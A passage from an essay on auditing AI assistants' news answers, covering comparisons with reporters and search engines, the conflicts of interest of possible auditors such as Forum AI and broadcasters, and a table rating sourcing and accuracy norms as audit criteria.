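Neither the EBU nor Forum AI had people answer the same questions, so nobody knows whether reporters working under similar conditions would do better than the assistants, which made errors in 41 percent of answers. That figure can't be compared with the errors Philip Meyer and Scott Maier found in nearly half of local newspaper stories. People named in the stories judged those errors, whereas a judge model assessed the assistants' answers, and a newspaper story may contain many more claims than an answer.

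An auditor could afford to compare the assistant fairly with experienced reporters. The reporters would answer the 300 questions about bridges with web access and half an hour per question, which comes to 150 hours of work. The auditor would then mix their answers with the assistant's before grading. The results would also test the standard, because a criterion that good reporters usually fail is probably too strict or badly written.

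For many users, though, the alternative to an assistant is a search engine rather than a reporter. *AI chatbots may be better than search engines* (Huo, 2026) describes a rare audit that compared the two, NPR and NewsGuard's test on foreign propaganda. The chatbots came out ahead, while AI summaries above the search results fared worse. Without the comparison, readers would have seen only a list of the chatbots' failures.

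### Who should do the auditing

Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as companies can't audit their own accounts. Developers do have the best access to their models, and their tests are useful for finding faults. But a developer chooses which tests to publish, and outsiders can't easily tell what it left out.

Forum AI is more independent, but it has interests too. Axios' *Campbell Brown co-launches Forum AI* (2025) reported that Brown, a former news anchor who once headed Meta's news operation, co-launched the company with $3 million from investors. According to the data provider Preqin, those investors included Perplexity, whose assistant was not among the four that NewsBench graded. Forum AI also sells judge models, reward models and annotated training data, and AI companies are natural customers for all three. A developer that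 trained on the company's judges would raise its NewsBench score without necessarily backing its claims any better. None of this is evidence that the results are biased.

Broadcasters know what good sourcing looks like, but they compete with assistants for readers. The EBU used its findings to argue for more control over its members' content, and journalists at the Canadian broadcaster CBC/Radio-Canada graded ChatGPT while their employer was suing OpenAI. Governments can demand access that journalists can't get, but officials who grade answers about elections have an obvious interest in what those answers say.

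Every plausible auditor has some interest, so it makes sense to have several whose interests differ, for the same reason it makes sense to have independent sources. Broadcasters and an evaluation company, using different graders and models a year apart, both found that good sourcing and factual accuracy don't reliably go together. Their agreement makes the finding more credible than either audit alone would.

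Auditors should also let others check their work. Forum AI sensibly keeps its questions secret so that developers can't train on them, but it also doesn't publish its full procedure for grading neutrality. It replaces about 500 questions a month, so it could publish the old ones with the answers and grades. Critics could then regrade a sample without seeing the current questions.

### The norms as audit criteria

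An audit criterion is strong if an outsider can observe it, if competent graders agree on it and if the result would lead someone to act. The norms do well on different parts of this test:

| Norm | How an auditor could test it | Main difficulty | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| The cited page supports the claim | Read the saved page | Trivial claims raise the score | Strong |
| The claim is true | Research it, with a third expert to settle disputes | Experts often disagree | Fair |
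| The model used the source it cites | Remove the source and ask again | Requires control over what the model reads | Weak from outside, fair with access |
| The source is close to the facts | Ask who observed what | The type of source is only a rough guide | Fair |
| The sources are independent | Trace each one to its origin | Up to a morning per claim | Fair, for small samples |
| Confidence matches accuracy | Compare stated probabilities with known answers | Requires hundreds of answers | Strong |
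| Inference is marked as inference | Compare each sentence with its source | Middling agreement | Fair, with three graders |
| Others can test the claim | Request the records behind randomly chosen answers | The company has to cooperate | Strong |
| Errors get corrected | Report confirmed errors and retest | Takes weeks | Strong |

Moving from training to auditing helps most with two norms, openness to challenge and correction, because both depend largely on the company. An auditor could report 50 confirmed errors through the ordinary complaint form, wait a month, and then ask the assistant each question ten more times. If the company cooperated, the auditor could also check whether it had notified the people who received the wrong answers.

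With 100 hours, an auditor could spend 50 comparing 3,000 claims with their cited pages, at a minute each, and the other 50 tracing about a dozen claims to their origins to check whether their sources are independent. A dozen cases are too few for a reliable rate, but even one answer whose four links all lead back to the same inspection report would give the developer a concrete fault to investigate.
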